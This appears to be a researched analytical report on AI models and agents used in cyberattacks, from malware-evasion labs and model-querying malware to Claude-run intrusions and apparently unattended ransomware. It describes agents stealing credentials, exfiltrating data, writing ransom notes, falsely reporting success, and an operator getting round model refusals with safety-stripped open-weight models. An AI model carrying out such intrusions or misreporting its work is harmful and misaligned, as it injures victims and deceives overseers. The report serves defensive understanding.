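The attacker built a small lab of virtual machines (simulated computers). One ran Sophos' security product, another ran a competitor's, and a third ran neither and served as a control. The control helped show whether malware had failed because a security product caught it or because it was broken, in which case it would probably fail on all three machines.

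About a dozen agents worked in this lab through a commercial programming tool, with Claude Opus 4.5 setting the rules for the others. Some read articles by security researchers, extracted attack techniques, tried to reproduce them and reported the results, while others wrote documentation or set up machines. The attacker had defined the agents' roles, and Sophos found that the work on avoiding detection followed a structured test cycle in which a person reviewed results and requested changes. GTG-20006's agents, by contrast, were set up to repeat the cycle on their own.

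The lab produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. Sophos estimates that the agents cut the full cycle from weeks to days, and says the attacker later deployed ransomware and stole data.

The success rate is less certain. At first the agents reported that most modules failed. After several rounds they reported almost universal success, but Sophos says the documented test output doesn't necessarily support this, and it doesn't know why. Sophos has an interest in doubting that malware beat its own product, but the agents' summaries are weak evidence without matching test results. Sophos discovered the lab because an unfamiliar device had registered under a customer's account and was setting off alerts, so at least some of the malware was being caught.

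The attacker's system included a program for exploring a victim's network. Sophos found that it picked each step from a fixed set of actions, without using a language model. But it collected results, chose a next step and sent out new tasks much as an agent does, so investigators who saw only its activity on a network might have concluded that an AI was in charge.

### Malware that calls a model while it runs

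In the GTG-20006 and STAC6994 cases, the attackers used models on their own side, and the victim received a finished program. A few pieces of malware instead contact a model after reaching the victim's machine and use its answer to decide what to do or to obtain new code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) presented such malware in November 2025 as a new phase of AI misuse, and Axios' *AI-powered malware is here* (2025) covered the finding. Researchers' later findings look less dramatic.

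| Malware | What it asks a model for | Where it was found |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL, also called LameHug | Commands for exploring an infected Windows computer | Real operations against Ukraine |
| PROMPTFLUX | Changes to its own code | Experimental samples |
| HONESTCUE | Code that downloads and runs more malware | Samples, probably from a proof of concept |
| PROMPTSPY | Where to tap or swipe on an Android phone | Samples and an apparent delivery site, but no infections seen by its discoverer |

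PROMPTSTEAL is the clearest real case of malware that uses a model to generate its commands. The model, an open-weight one on a hosted service, generated commands suited to each computer, so analysts who examined the file alone couldn't see exactly which commands it would run. Sophos reports that Ukraine's cyber response team links the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, the group Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard.

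The HONESTCUE malware appeared in September 2025. It requests its second-stage code from Gemini and runs it in memory, which leaves no file on disk for a scanner to find. Google Threat Intelligence Group couldn't connect it to any known group. The many small changes between samples, all apparently uploaded by one person, suggested that an individual or a small team was still testing the idea. In May, Google described HONESTCUE somewhat differently, as requesting ways to disguise its code from Gemini.

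The Android malware PROMPTSPY uses Gemini to handle different screen layouts, since a fixed list of taps that works on one phone may fail on another. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap or swipe. In the version that the security company ESET first described in February 2026, the malware used these instructions to stop the phone from closing the malicious app. Help Net Security's *PromptSpy* notes that the Gemini feature is a small part of the code. The malware's other functions include recording the screen and blocking attempts to uninstall it.

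Google Threat Intelligence Group later found that PROMPTSPY's design lets the attacker give the model other goals, and presented the malware as a sign of a shift toward autonomous attacks. ESET had seen no infections and thought it might be a proof of concept, although SecurityWeek reports that ESET also found a website apparently meant to deliver it to people in Argentina. Someone may therefore have been preparing a real campaign, but there is no public evidence that the model ever controlled a victim's phone.

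Finding a malware sample doesn't necessarily mean that attackers have used it. Earlier, in August 2025, ESET reported PromptLock, described as the first AI-powered ransomware. According to Sophos, it later turned out to be most likely an academic demonstration.

Malware that calls a model from the victim's machine has to contact an AI service. Defenders can notice this contact, and the company that runs the service can cut off access. PROMPTSPY's makers designed it so that its access key could be replaced remotely if that happened. Malware that carried its own model would not need the service, but according to Sophos, the threat intelligence company Recorded Future knew of no confirmed case. Using AI only to build the malware leaves no such trace on the victim's machine, which may be one reason attackers do this much more often than they build AI into malware.

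### Is any of this new?

These tasks predate AI models. Conti, for example, paid people to keep retesting its malware against antivirus updates. Sophos concludes that AI is shortening attacks rather than producing new types, though it calls the evidence of entirely new types "limited rather than absent." CyberInsider reports that Google's researchers similarly found the credential theft operation significant for its speed and independence, not its techniques.

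The speedup is plausible but poorly measured. Sophos' "weeks to days" is an estimate for one attacker, with no comparison group that did the same work by hand. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's view that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces for investigators.

Still, a large enough change in speed can have effects that a small one doesn't. The most important change in the GTG-20006 case is that the group no longer needed a skilled programmer's time to recover from a detection. Defenders have relied for decades on attackers needing that time. If many attackers come to need very little of it, recognizing known files will be much less useful, even if every technique in the malware is familiar.

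Malware that queries a model while it runs is more plausibly a new kind of malware, because even its author doesn't know exactly what it will do on a given machine. But malware that changes its own code to avoid detection has existed since the early 1990s, and the known examples of malware that queries a model mostly use it to produce routine commands or code that a programmer could have written in advance.

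## In a supervised operation, what does the model do and what does the human do?

In the supervised operations that companies have described, the model does most of the technical work inside the victim's network. People choose whom to attack, review at least some of the results, and turn what they steal into money or intelligence. The cases differ mainly in how often a person steps in. Some operators direct the model at each step, while others give it a goal and return hours later.

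### The extortion case of August 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to break into organizations, steal their data and threaten to publish it unless they paid. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organizations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

Claude scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones. During the break-ins, it identified the most important servers, extracted passwords, and gave the criminal live guidance on gaining wider access rights and reaching other machines. After the thefts, it sorted the stolen records, used the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, occasionally more, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Claude also wrote "profit plans"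 that listed options such as extorting the organization, selling its data to other criminals, or blackmailing the people in the records.

The criminal gave Claude written instructions that set out his preferred methods and highest-priority targets. He also worked with it during the intrusions, though Anthropic doesn't say how often he intervened.

Anthropic has described the human operator's role in ways that are hard to reconcile. In August 2025 it wrote that Claude made "both tactical and strategic decisions," including how to get into networks and which data to take. OODA Loop's *vibe hacking is now a top ai threat* quotes Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, saying Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end." But Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, says that in the same kind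 of operation, humans "remained very much in the loop directing operations."

These statements could all be true. A model can work out a ransom figure while a person decides whether to send the note, and "end-to-end" may refer to the range of tasks rather than the absence of a person. But Anthropic's emphasis changed with its purpose. In August it presented the case as a new stage in cybercrime, and by November it was using the case as an example of the older, human-run approach, in contrast to a newer case.

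### GTG-1002, phase by phase

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

The group had built scaffolding that divided an attack into small technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude, and kept track of the results. Most of the tools Claude used were ordinary open-source security-testing programs. The group put most of its own programming effort into connecting these tools to the model.

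A person began each campaign by entering a target. Claude then did the reconnaissance with little or no human guidance, often on several targets at once, and kept separate notes on each. It cataloged the systems it could reach from the internet, studied how users signed in, and looked for possible weaknesses.

Next, Claude looked for a flaw that would let it in, wrote an exploit, tested it and produced a report. The operation then paused until an operator read the report and decided whether Claude should enter the network.

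Once inside a network, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, tried them on the systems it found, and worked out which systems each one gave access to. The operators reviewed the credentials and authorized their use for lateral movement. Anthropic writes in one passage that people authorized the use of stolen credentials in general, but in another that they authorized access only to "particularly sensitive systems." Under the second description, Claude could have moved through much of a network without human approval.

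Claude had the most freedom in handling data. At one technology company it searched databases, extracted information, picked out what was proprietary and sorted it by its value to an intelligence service. A person made the final decision about what to take and keep. Throughout the campaign, Claude also wrote notes that let a different operator continue the work. Anthropic has evidence that the group eventually passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying.

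The operation therefore had approval points before exploitation, before the use of stolen credentials, and before the final theft. These gave people less control than it might seem, because a good deal happened before each one. In Anthropic's example of an exploitation, Claude tested the exploit and confirmed that it worked before the operator gave approval. In its example of a database theft, Claude signed in with stolen credentials, created a hidden account for later use, downloaded the data and analyzed it, all before the operator's review. The operator then approved the "final exfiltration targets," so he may have been choosing which data to keep rather than whether to copy any.

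### What does "80 to 90%" measure?

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical work" independently and that people contributed 10 to 20% of "total effort." These may not be shares of the same total, even though the ranges are complementary. Tactical work presumably means carrying out the attack, while total effort could also include building the scaffolding, choosing targets and planning. Anthropic says it drew on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but it doesn't explain how it turned these into a percentage.

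Its two examples contain enough detail to try some other measures:

| Measure | Finding and using a flaw | Copying a database |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's time | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 6 hours |
| Operator's time | 2 to 10 minutes | 5 to 20 minutes |
| Operator's share of the time | 0.8 to 14% | 1.4 to 14% |
| Steps listed for Claude | 14 | 9 |
| Steps listed for the operator | 2 | 2 |
| Operator's share of the steps | 12.5% | 18% |
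| Operator's share of the approvals shown | 100% | 100% |

The operator's share of the time runs from about 1% (2 minutes of human work alongside 4 hours of Claude's) to about 14% (10 minutes alongside 1 hour). At the midpoint of each time range, the share is about 4% in the first example and 5% in the second, well below Anthropic's 10 to 20%. The difference may be human work that the examples leave out, such as choosing the target.

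Counting the listed steps gives human shares of 12.5% and 18%, which fall within Anthropic's range. This is probably a coincidence, because the number of steps depends on how finely one divides the work. Anthropic lists "reviews AI findings" as one operator step, but could easily have split it into five. Counting individual requests would make the human share much smaller. At its busiest, the operation made thousands of requests, several per second. In a hypothetical set of 2,000 requests, ten human instructions would make up only 0.5%.

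Decisions are the hardest to count. The operator made every decision that the run is known to have paused for, but Claude made many smaller ones, such as which password to try on which server. Counting them all equally would make the operator look almost irrelevant, even though he could have ended the attack by saying no.

The right measure depends on the question, and time is useful for estimating how many attacks one person can run at once. If the model's work and the operator's review alternate, an operator who spends 10 minutes for each hour of Claude's work can run 7 attacks at once, and one who spends 2 minutes for every 4 hours can, in theory, run 121. Both figures assume that the operator switches between attacks instantly and never has to investigate a confusing result.

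Actions matter more than decisions to the victim's security staff, who can observe only the actions. Who makes the decisions affects whether the attack would continue if the operator stopped responding. In this operation, Claude could have continued reconnaissance on its own until the next approval point.

None of these measures account for the different amounts of work a model and a person do in an hour. If a team would have needed 40 hours (again an invented number) to do what Claude did in four, an operator who contributed ten minutes did about 0.4% of the work, measured in human hours. The measures also leave out people who never used Claude, including the teams that later received access to the victims' networks.

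### How far can outsiders check the account?

Anthropic's November 2025 account included no technical indicators, which are traces such as server addresses or file fingerprints that other organizations can search for in their own records. Anthropic said it had notified affected organizations and authorities, and it shared information with industry partners. But other security teams couldn't use the public account to look for the same attackers.

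The group's use of common tools partly explains the omission, since a widely used scanning program doesn't identify the person who ran it, but server addresses could still have been useful. In September 2026 Anthropic published a much fuller account of other operations, with indicators for several of them but still none for GTG-1002. Publishing such details lets outsiders compare them with their own evidence, as ReversingLabs could with its samples of GTG-20006's malware.

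The evidence for Claude's independence is also uneven. Anthropic argues that the pace of the requests proves that the model was working by itself. A person couldn't have typed several instructions per second, but an ordinary scanning program also works faster than a person, so speed doesn't show how much judgment each step required. Anthropic's report that Claude took in far more data than it wrote as text is more informative, because it suggests that Claude was analyzing stolen material and not explaining things to the operator.

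The campaign had only a handful of confirmed successes among about 30 targets, but even a failed attack can still show how people and a model divided the work. The success rate is hard to judge because no one knows how often human spies succeed against similar organizations. Anthropic's count is also a minimum, because it includes only the intrusions that the company could confirm. The low count does undermine any suggestion that the group had found a reliable way into well-defended companies. Claude sometimes invented or exaggerated results, so the group's operators had to check which of its claimed successes were real.

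The September 2026 account makes the general arrangement more believable. Anthropic says every class of attacker it investigated had adopted GTG-1002's way of working, some with considerable success. The French-speaking political hacker who attacked European parties and media got into the internal systems of at least 14 of the 42 targets Anthropic tracked. But this is still Anthropic's evidence for its own claim. The BOSSAI case below, which a different company investigated using the attacker's own files, provides independent evidence that one operator can run several attacking agents, though it can't confirm the percentage for GTG-1002.

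### GTG-50014: goals instead of instructions

A human operator can choose the target and still know little about what the model does there. Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several criminals it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. They often gave Claude a general goal, such as using a stolen credential or retrieving data from a broad set of targets. Claude then examined the network, wrote and ran programs, summarized its findings and tried again until it finished the task.

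According to Anthropic, the operators very often may not have understood the networks they were attacking or how to find the valuable data in them. They left those details to the model.

This arrangement could be very fast. In one breach of a software company, large-scale data theft followed within hours of first access. In another, a single stolen access token led to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. One affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The operation also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which keep users signed in, from over 40 organizations in about 34 hours. Anthropic says AI agents did nearly all of this work.

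The affiliates didn't all work the same way. In another attack on a software provider, Claude helped the attacker understand the company's systems and build tools for copying data in bulk, which is closer to assistance.

The people did much of the work after the theft. After taking more than a terabyte of data from a technology company, the criminals put it on a public website to pressure the victim into paying. One of the criminals ran a shop for stolen payment cards. Another claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he had broken into and extorted.

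GTG-50014 shows a weakness in using approval points to measure human control, because approval is meaningful only if the operator understands what he is approving. Suppose an agent reports that it can copy a customer database, and the operator says yes without knowing what else is on that server. He has formally made the decision, but almost everything he knows about it comes from the model's summary. Such an attack is supervised, but the supervision is limited, and Anthropic places some of GTG-50014's work at the most autonomous end of its range.

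### GTG-10007: people who read the output

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking team, divided the work differently. It mostly developed standing workflows and used their output. Anthropic identified two of the operators as computing students at a university in Hunan province and says the team targeted about 50 organizations worldwide.

In one workflow, the operators chose which sectors to attack, and agents looked for exposed systems, checked them against known flaws and used each round's findings to widen the next search. In another, agents looked for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. They suggested where a flaw might be, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in the team's own lab. In one month, the work on network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which went into the operators' private collection.

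The operators became more directly involved when a workflow found a way in, or when they got in with weak or stolen passwords. Even during this "hands-on" work, Claude did much of the work of exploring the network, collecting credentials and copying data.

The team worked this directly only on victims in China, although it used its workflows to attack targets worldwide. Anthropic doesn't explain why. The operators may have found Chinese systems easier to understand, or they may have been particularly interested in those organizations. The team also stole names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. If its hands-on work was limited to China, the workflows must have carried out that theft with much less human involvement.

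An operator who reads a workflow's output, rather than approving each stage of an attack, can ignore a hundred poor results and follow up the one that looks promising. He loses some reading time to the model's mistakes, but no more than that as long as its failed attempts don't alert anyone who could stop the attack.

### BOSSAI: one operator, twelve agents

A human operator can run out of time to read what the agents produce, as a case from Taiwan shows. *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026 by the research unit of the security company Acronis, describes a system of 12 agents that attacked hundreds of organizations in 11 countries. Acronis concluded that one person ran it. *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only some of the agents were active. Their assigned tasks included managing infrastructure, scanning, writing reports and exploiting flaws.

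The evidence comes from the attacker's server, which held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations and a history of the attacker's own commands, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026).

The agents couldn't communicate with each other, so the operator copied one agent's output and pasted it into another. Commercial models helped him build infrastructure, but Acronis says they repeatedly refused to help with the attacks themselves. For those, he used open-weight models with their safety training removed, which ran on his own equipment and were less effective.

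The operator had instructed the agents not to bother him. They therefore made some decisions that he would probably have wanted to make himself, and skipped potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, because they treated those targets as outside their assignment. They also produced more material than one person could easily handle, some of it wrong. The theoretical operator supervising 121 attacks at once would have the same problem on a larger scale.

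The agents targeted hundreds of organizations and accessed systems or collected data at about ten of them, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. The Hacker News reports that in Thailand they selected 489 potential targets at 45 institutions and took data from three universities. In Taiwan they copied emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei.

When Acronis published its findings, it didn't know what the attacker wanted, beyond presumably making money. Twelve days later, the Taiwanese authorities gave an account that involved more people. *駭客入侵消防救護系統！賣OHCA資訊協助殯葬業搶大體 桃園消防局：已調整安全機制* (張, 2026) reports the Investigation Bureau's allegation that three hackers set up BOSSAI. From April 2026, they allegedly used AI agents to steal dispatch information about people whose hearts had stopped before they reached a hospital, and sold it to funeral businesses, which could then approach the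 families before their competitors did.

*非法殯葬業者勾結駭客 AI入侵消防系統截聽救護通訊* (詹, 2026), a report for Taiwan's public broadcaster, adds that a man in the funeral trade allegedly conspired with the hackers. He also bought radios set to the fire service's channels to listen to ambulance crews directly. A court ordered him and two of the suspected hackers detained, and the third was released on bail. The report doesn't mention BOSSAI, but Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) links the investigation to Acronis' findings.

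It isn't clear how the three suspects fit with the single operator Acronis described. One man may have run the server while others helped to build the system or find customers. The charges are unproven. But if the authorities are right, the most detailed technical record of any case here still left out much of the human work, such as finding a corrupt funeral business, agreeing on a price and arriving at a grieving family's door.

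### What people kept

Anthropic concludes from its 2026 cases that "humans have retained the decisions that matter most to them," and names target selection, review of results and making money as examples. The cases above broadly support this, but people often kept only part of each task:

| Case | Choosing targets | Reviewing results | Using what they stole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion case, 2025 | The criminal set priorities, and scans found weak systems | The criminal directed the intrusions | Claude suggested amounts and wrote the notes for the criminal's demands |
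| GTG-1002 | Operators entered each target | Operators reviewed findings at approval points | Other teams probably continued the spying |
| GTG-50014 | Criminals set goals, often based on stolen credentials | Operators relied heavily on Claude's summaries | Criminals extorted victims and sold data |
| GTG-10007 | Operators chose sectors, and agents found systems | Operators read the workflows' output | Agents summarized and scored documents for the operators |
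| BOSSAI | The operator aimed the agents, and they chose among possible targets | The agents produced too much to review easily | People allegedly sold data to funeral businesses |

Anthropic doesn't report why the attackers kept these tasks. One plausible reason is that models are unreliable. An operator who can't trust a model's report of success has to check it, and Anthropic calls Claude's false results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

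If this is the main reason, we would expect people to stop reviewing results once software can check them. There are signs of this. A Russian-speaking extortionist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 had a workflow that retested his agents' findings to see whether they gave access, and added only the working ones to a report. GTG-20006's agents also tested their own rebuilt malware. It's much harder to write a test for whether a stolen document would interest an intelligence service.

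A model's unreliability doesn't force attackers to supervise it. BOSSAI's attacking agents ran on relatively weak models, and their operator told them to leave him alone. The operation was messy, but he could still steal data. Unreliability also doesn't easily explain why people, rather than models, choose the targets. A model may be bad at finding a way into a company, but that gives an attacker no reason to let it choose the company or to stop it from choosing.

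**The attacker's own risk** better explains where GTG-1002 required human approval. Reading a company's website is unlikely to alert anyone, but breaking in, using an employee's password and copying files are more likely to, and a spy who gets caught may lose access that took months to obtain. Criminal gangs had similar concerns before they used agents. After the American pipeline attack, REvil required its affiliates to get approval for their targets.

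The other cases fit this explanation less well. GTG-10007's operators used workflows to attack foreign governments but worked hands-on against victims in China, within reach of the local police. They may have wanted more control where a mistake was most dangerous to them, but someone mainly worried about arrest would have left those victims alone. The Taiwanese suspects allegedly did the selling themselves, and the selling led to their discovery. 詹 reports that investigators traced the scheme back to the hackers after someone in the funeral trade got into a heated argument with a bereaved family.

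The remaining explanation is **preference**. Choosing a target partly specifies what the attack is for, and even a more capable model wouldn't know that unless someone told it. If so, operators would make detailed choices when they want something specific and leave more to the model when many victims would do. The cases fit this fairly well. GTG-1002's operators entered particular organizations as targets, as spies would. GTG-50014's criminals could make money from almost any company with valuable data, so they could start with whichever credentials they had stolen.

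This is suggestive, but five cases can't establish it. Preference is also too convenient an explanation, because whatever task a person keeps, one can say afterwards that he preferred to keep it. It works best for explaining why operators choose the targets themselves. The model's unreliability better explains why they check its results, and risk better explains why some steps need their approval.

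Human operators do some of the work out of necessity rather than choice. Extortion and fraud involve buyers, victims and payments, and a model that can write a ransom note may not be able to find a trustworthy buyer. BOSSAI's operator presumably didn't want to paste text from one agent to another, but his scaffolding didn't do it for him. A better programmer could have automated that job with the same model.

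## Has any attack run without a human operator?

At least one attack has probably run without a human operator, in the sense that no person acted between the start of the run and the break-in. The two best candidates are JadePuffer, a ransomware attack that became public in July 2026, and exploit_agent, a system Google described that November. People prepared both, and the conclusion that nobody intervened during the attacks is partly an inference.

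### The view in early 2026

Companies and researchers published more cautious assessments at the start of the year. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described attackers as using AI tools "to assist in cyber operations." It also found that leading models struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows, which is a serious handicap in an intrusion, where many steps fail at first.

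The same month, Google wrote that attackers were just beginning to show interest in building agents, and mentioned agents only as a help in developing malware and tools. In March, Microsoft wrote that it hadn't seen attackers use agents on a large scale, which it attributed to the agents' unreliability and the risk to attackers of relying on them. It found that attackers inside networks used models to plan their movements and solve problems, but not to automate the movement itself.

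These assessments may well have been right at the time. Microsoft's was about scale, so a few unattended attacks wouldn't have contradicted it. But the situation changed within months. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described attackers' "industrial-scale" use of models, although that phrase includes simple assistance. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) quotes the company as saying in November that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived."

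### JadePuffer: what Sysdig saw

The cloud security company Sysdig published its account of the attack, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), on July 1, 2026. The title is Sysdig's name for the attacker. Clark calls the attack the first documented case of "agentic ransomware," meaning an extortion operation that a language model runs from start to finish.

The attack began on a server with a known flaw in Langflow, a popular tool for building AI applications. The agent searched this server for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and looked for other systems it could reach. It then used the server to attack its real target, a separate database server, and signed in there with an administrator's password. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and then deleted whole databases.

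Sysdig captured more than 600 separate pieces of code that the attacker sent through the first server, along with their timing and some of their results. In one sequence, the agent created an administrator account for itself and failed to log in. It sent a correction 31 seconds later, and the login worked 11 seconds after that.

The first server may have been a decoy for observing attackers, since Clark mentions a "jail" and text planted for the attacker to read. This would explain why Sysdig has much better records than an ordinary victim would. But the database server was a different machine, and Sysdig's evidence about it comes from what passed through the first server.

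Nobody at Sysdig saw the model itself. Clark infers that one was in charge, and gives four reasons, which aren't equally strong:

- The code contained long comments explaining the purpose of each step, including which databases were the most valuable. This suggests that a model wrote the code, but a person could still have decided when to run it.
- The agent corrected its mistakes quickly, and each correction fit the particular error. A person with a chatbot might manage one such repair in 31 seconds, but hardly a long series of them.
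- The attacker responded to the planted text in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text. This rules out a simple script, though not a person.
- The payment address in the ransom note matches a sample address in Bitcoin's documentation, which a model could have reproduced from its training data. But the address is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Clark says he can't tell whether the model made it up or the operator supplied it, because Sysdig never saw the agent's instructions.

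Together, these reasons make it very likely that no person wrote or approved the individual steps. They don't rule out that someone was watching, or adjusted the agent between sessions. Sysdig saw the agent respond to planted text in sessions that were weeks apart, so an operator would have had time to make changes.

The agent generated a random encryption key, displayed it once and didn't save it, so Sysdig concluded that the victim couldn't recover the records even by paying. The unsaved key is a small additional sign that nobody was checking the agent's work, because an extortionist who was watching would presumably have kept it to sell to the victim.

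Some of the agent's claims about its own actions may also be false. The agent wrote in a code comment that it had already copied the victim's data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence that it had.

It isn't clear which model the attacker used. *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Clark first mentioned several models and cited access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini. He later explained that the agent had stolen those keys from the Langflow server, so they don't show which model ran the attack. Without knowing the model, outsiders can't ask the company that developed it to check the story against the company's logs.

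### exploit_agent: from patch to intrusion

When a software maker publishes a patch, anyone can compare the new code with the old and try to work out which flaw it fixes. Computers without the patch remain vulnerable. Suppose the maker of Norland Freight's website software releases a patch on Monday and Norland installs it on Friday. An attacker who understands the flaw by Tuesday has three days to use it.

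The exploit_agent system automates this work. According to Otto, it links several AI agents that use both leading models and locally run ones. The agents continuously compare widely used software before and after each patch, infer what the flaw was, write an exploit and run it. The system does not stop for human approval between the release of a patch and the attack.

Google Threat Intelligence Group published its findings on November 16, 2026. Its researchers had found the system on a server that its owner had left exposed to the internet. The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are small programs that give an attacker control of a web server. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells.

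The stolen data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The attribution to Russian speakers is based on comments in the code, including an instruction to enter access keys in a settings file and not in a chat. Google didn't name a group or a state. The comments are suggestive, but they show only what language they were written in. A person or a model could have written them, and an operator can use software that somebody else made. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) therefore says only that a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it, or both.

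The claim that the system attacked without a human operator also combines observation with inference. Researchers could see from the code that it was able to launch an attack without human approval, but that doesn't establish that it obtained the stolen data that way. Google says it identified attackers using such tools to break in with no human in the loop, but Matthews notes that the company didn't disclose how many organizations the system had successfully attacked.

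Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described the finding more modestly to Information Age, as an "attempted break-in" that the system could prepare and launch from a patch with nobody directing the individual stages. Such a system could try this for weeks and mostly fail, while its owner gets into the same websites with the password-guessing script. Google may have logs that rule this out, but it hasn't published a success rate that would.

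Attacks run without an operator may fail often. On October 21, developers patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and that most of them didn't work and were probably AI-generated. But a high failure rate matters less for an unattended system, because nobody has to spend time on each attempt.

### The Swiss cases

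On November 26, 2026, the director of Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, Florian Schütz, said in a broadcast interview that his agency had confirmed the country's first five attacks with AI agents, four of which had succeeded. Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, such as electricity, drinking water and telecommunications, and two of those succeeded. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) also reports that there were no major disruptions and that the attackers are unknown.

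These cases have official confirmation, which JadePuffer and exploit_agent lack, but the public knows much less about them. The agency hasn't named the victims. Two days before the interview, it said the agents had got into the victims' systems in every case then known. It didn't explain why the count then changed. It named two attack tools as examples of what is available online, but didn't say that anyone had used them in these five attacks.

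The agency describes the tools as agents that find weaknesses and carry out attacks on their own, but an operator can still supervise this type of software. The Hacker News doesn't explain how investigators recognized the agents or what the people behind them did. The Swiss cases are therefore good evidence that agents have broken into important organizations, but weaker evidence that they did so without a human operator.

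The figures also don't mean that such attacks succeed 80% of the time, because the victims came forward voluntarily and a company is more likely to notice and report an attack that worked. The agency also says that the number of AI attack tools freely accessible online has nearly doubled since October, but this doesn't measure how many attacks took place.

Other governments published similar warnings that week. Italy's national incident response team said that, in cases it had observed firsthand, autonomous agents broke into a large number of systems within a few hours. It said the agents worked in parallel without human input, which goes further than the Swiss account. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September, a broader category that can include attacks without agents.

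Because an agent's individual actions look like normal traffic, the Italian bulletin advises defenders to study the wider pattern, such as the source and frequency of requests, the volume of data transferred and the sequence of events. These clues can show that an attack is running at machine speed, but they are much less useful for telling whether a person is watching and could step in.

### Which attack was first?

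Several publishers have described an AI-run attack as the first of its kind, and most of the claims are compatible because they are about different things:

| Published | Case | What was supposedly new | What limits the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | GTG-1002 | AI orchestrated an espionage campaign | People approved important steps |
| July 2026 | JadePuffer | A model ran a whole ransomware operation | The agent used known flaws and a password it hadn't stolen during the recorded attack |
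| November 2026 | exploit_agent | AI worked out a flaw, wrote an exploit and used it to break in | Google hasn't said how many break-ins succeeded |
| November 2026 | The Swiss cases | Agents attacked Swiss organizations | The operators' role is unknown |

Otto reports that Google's analysts believe exploit_agent carried out the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end. That can't be right if Sysdig's account of JadePuffer is accurate. But Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, made a narrower claim to Information Age, calling the attack "the first example that we identified" of an attacker automating the discovery of a flaw, the writing of the exploit and the break-in. JadePuffer's agent relied on flaws that were already public, so it doesn't contradict her claim.

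Claims about JadePuffer have become weaker over time. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, call it the first documented ransomware operation that a language model performed entirely. By late August, the notes to *JADEPUFFER* (2026), a Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode with Clark as a guest, described it as "one of the first" and mentioned "the direction of a threat actor."

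The ransomware attack probably wasn't the first intrusion by an agent that Sysdig had described. Plushcap's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, a summary of an earlier Sysdig report, describes an agent that went from one compromised application to control of a whole cluster of machines. That case wasn't ransomware, so Sysdig's two claims don't contradict each other. Happe and colleagues mention that an open-source agent tool autonomously broke into Thailand's Ministry of Finance.

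These claims cover only documented attacks, and an earlier unattended attack could easily have gone unrecognized. Self-spreading programs called worms have also been breaking into computers without a human operator since the 1980s, long before attackers had AI models. Unlike a worm, which follows steps its author wrote in advance, JadePuffer's agent worked out a new approach when it met an unexpected error.

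### What does "without a human" leave out?

Days after Sysdig's report appeared, Clark explained that a person had been involved in JadePuffer after all, though not in the technical execution. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* quotes him as saying that a human "set up and pointed the operation." The published cases suggest that people still did four kinds of work before and after the run:

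- **Building the system.** In JadePuffer, a person arranged the command-and-control server and another server for stolen data. The settings file in exploit_agent expected a user to supply access keys for the models.
- **Supplying accounts.** JadePuffer's agent entered the database server with a password that it hadn't found during the recorded attack. According to Clark, someone had obtained it in an earlier break-in and handed it over.
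- **Setting the scope.** Clark says a human chose JadePuffer's victim. The French websites in the exploit_agent case suggest that somebody chose a country and certain industries, although they might simply have been running the software that the system had learned to attack.
- **Using the results.** JadePuffer's ransom note gave an email address, and somebody would have had to read the replies, negotiate and collect the money.

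The credential theft operation of spring 2026 had a similar pattern, since the attacker wrote the agents' instructions beforehand, as CyberInsider explains.

Clark's account of the human role is partly inference. In his original report, he wrote that it was unknown where the database password came from and that Sysdig couldn't see how the operator had configured the agent. A person is the obvious source of the password, but an agent could also have stolen it in an earlier run that Sysdig didn't record.

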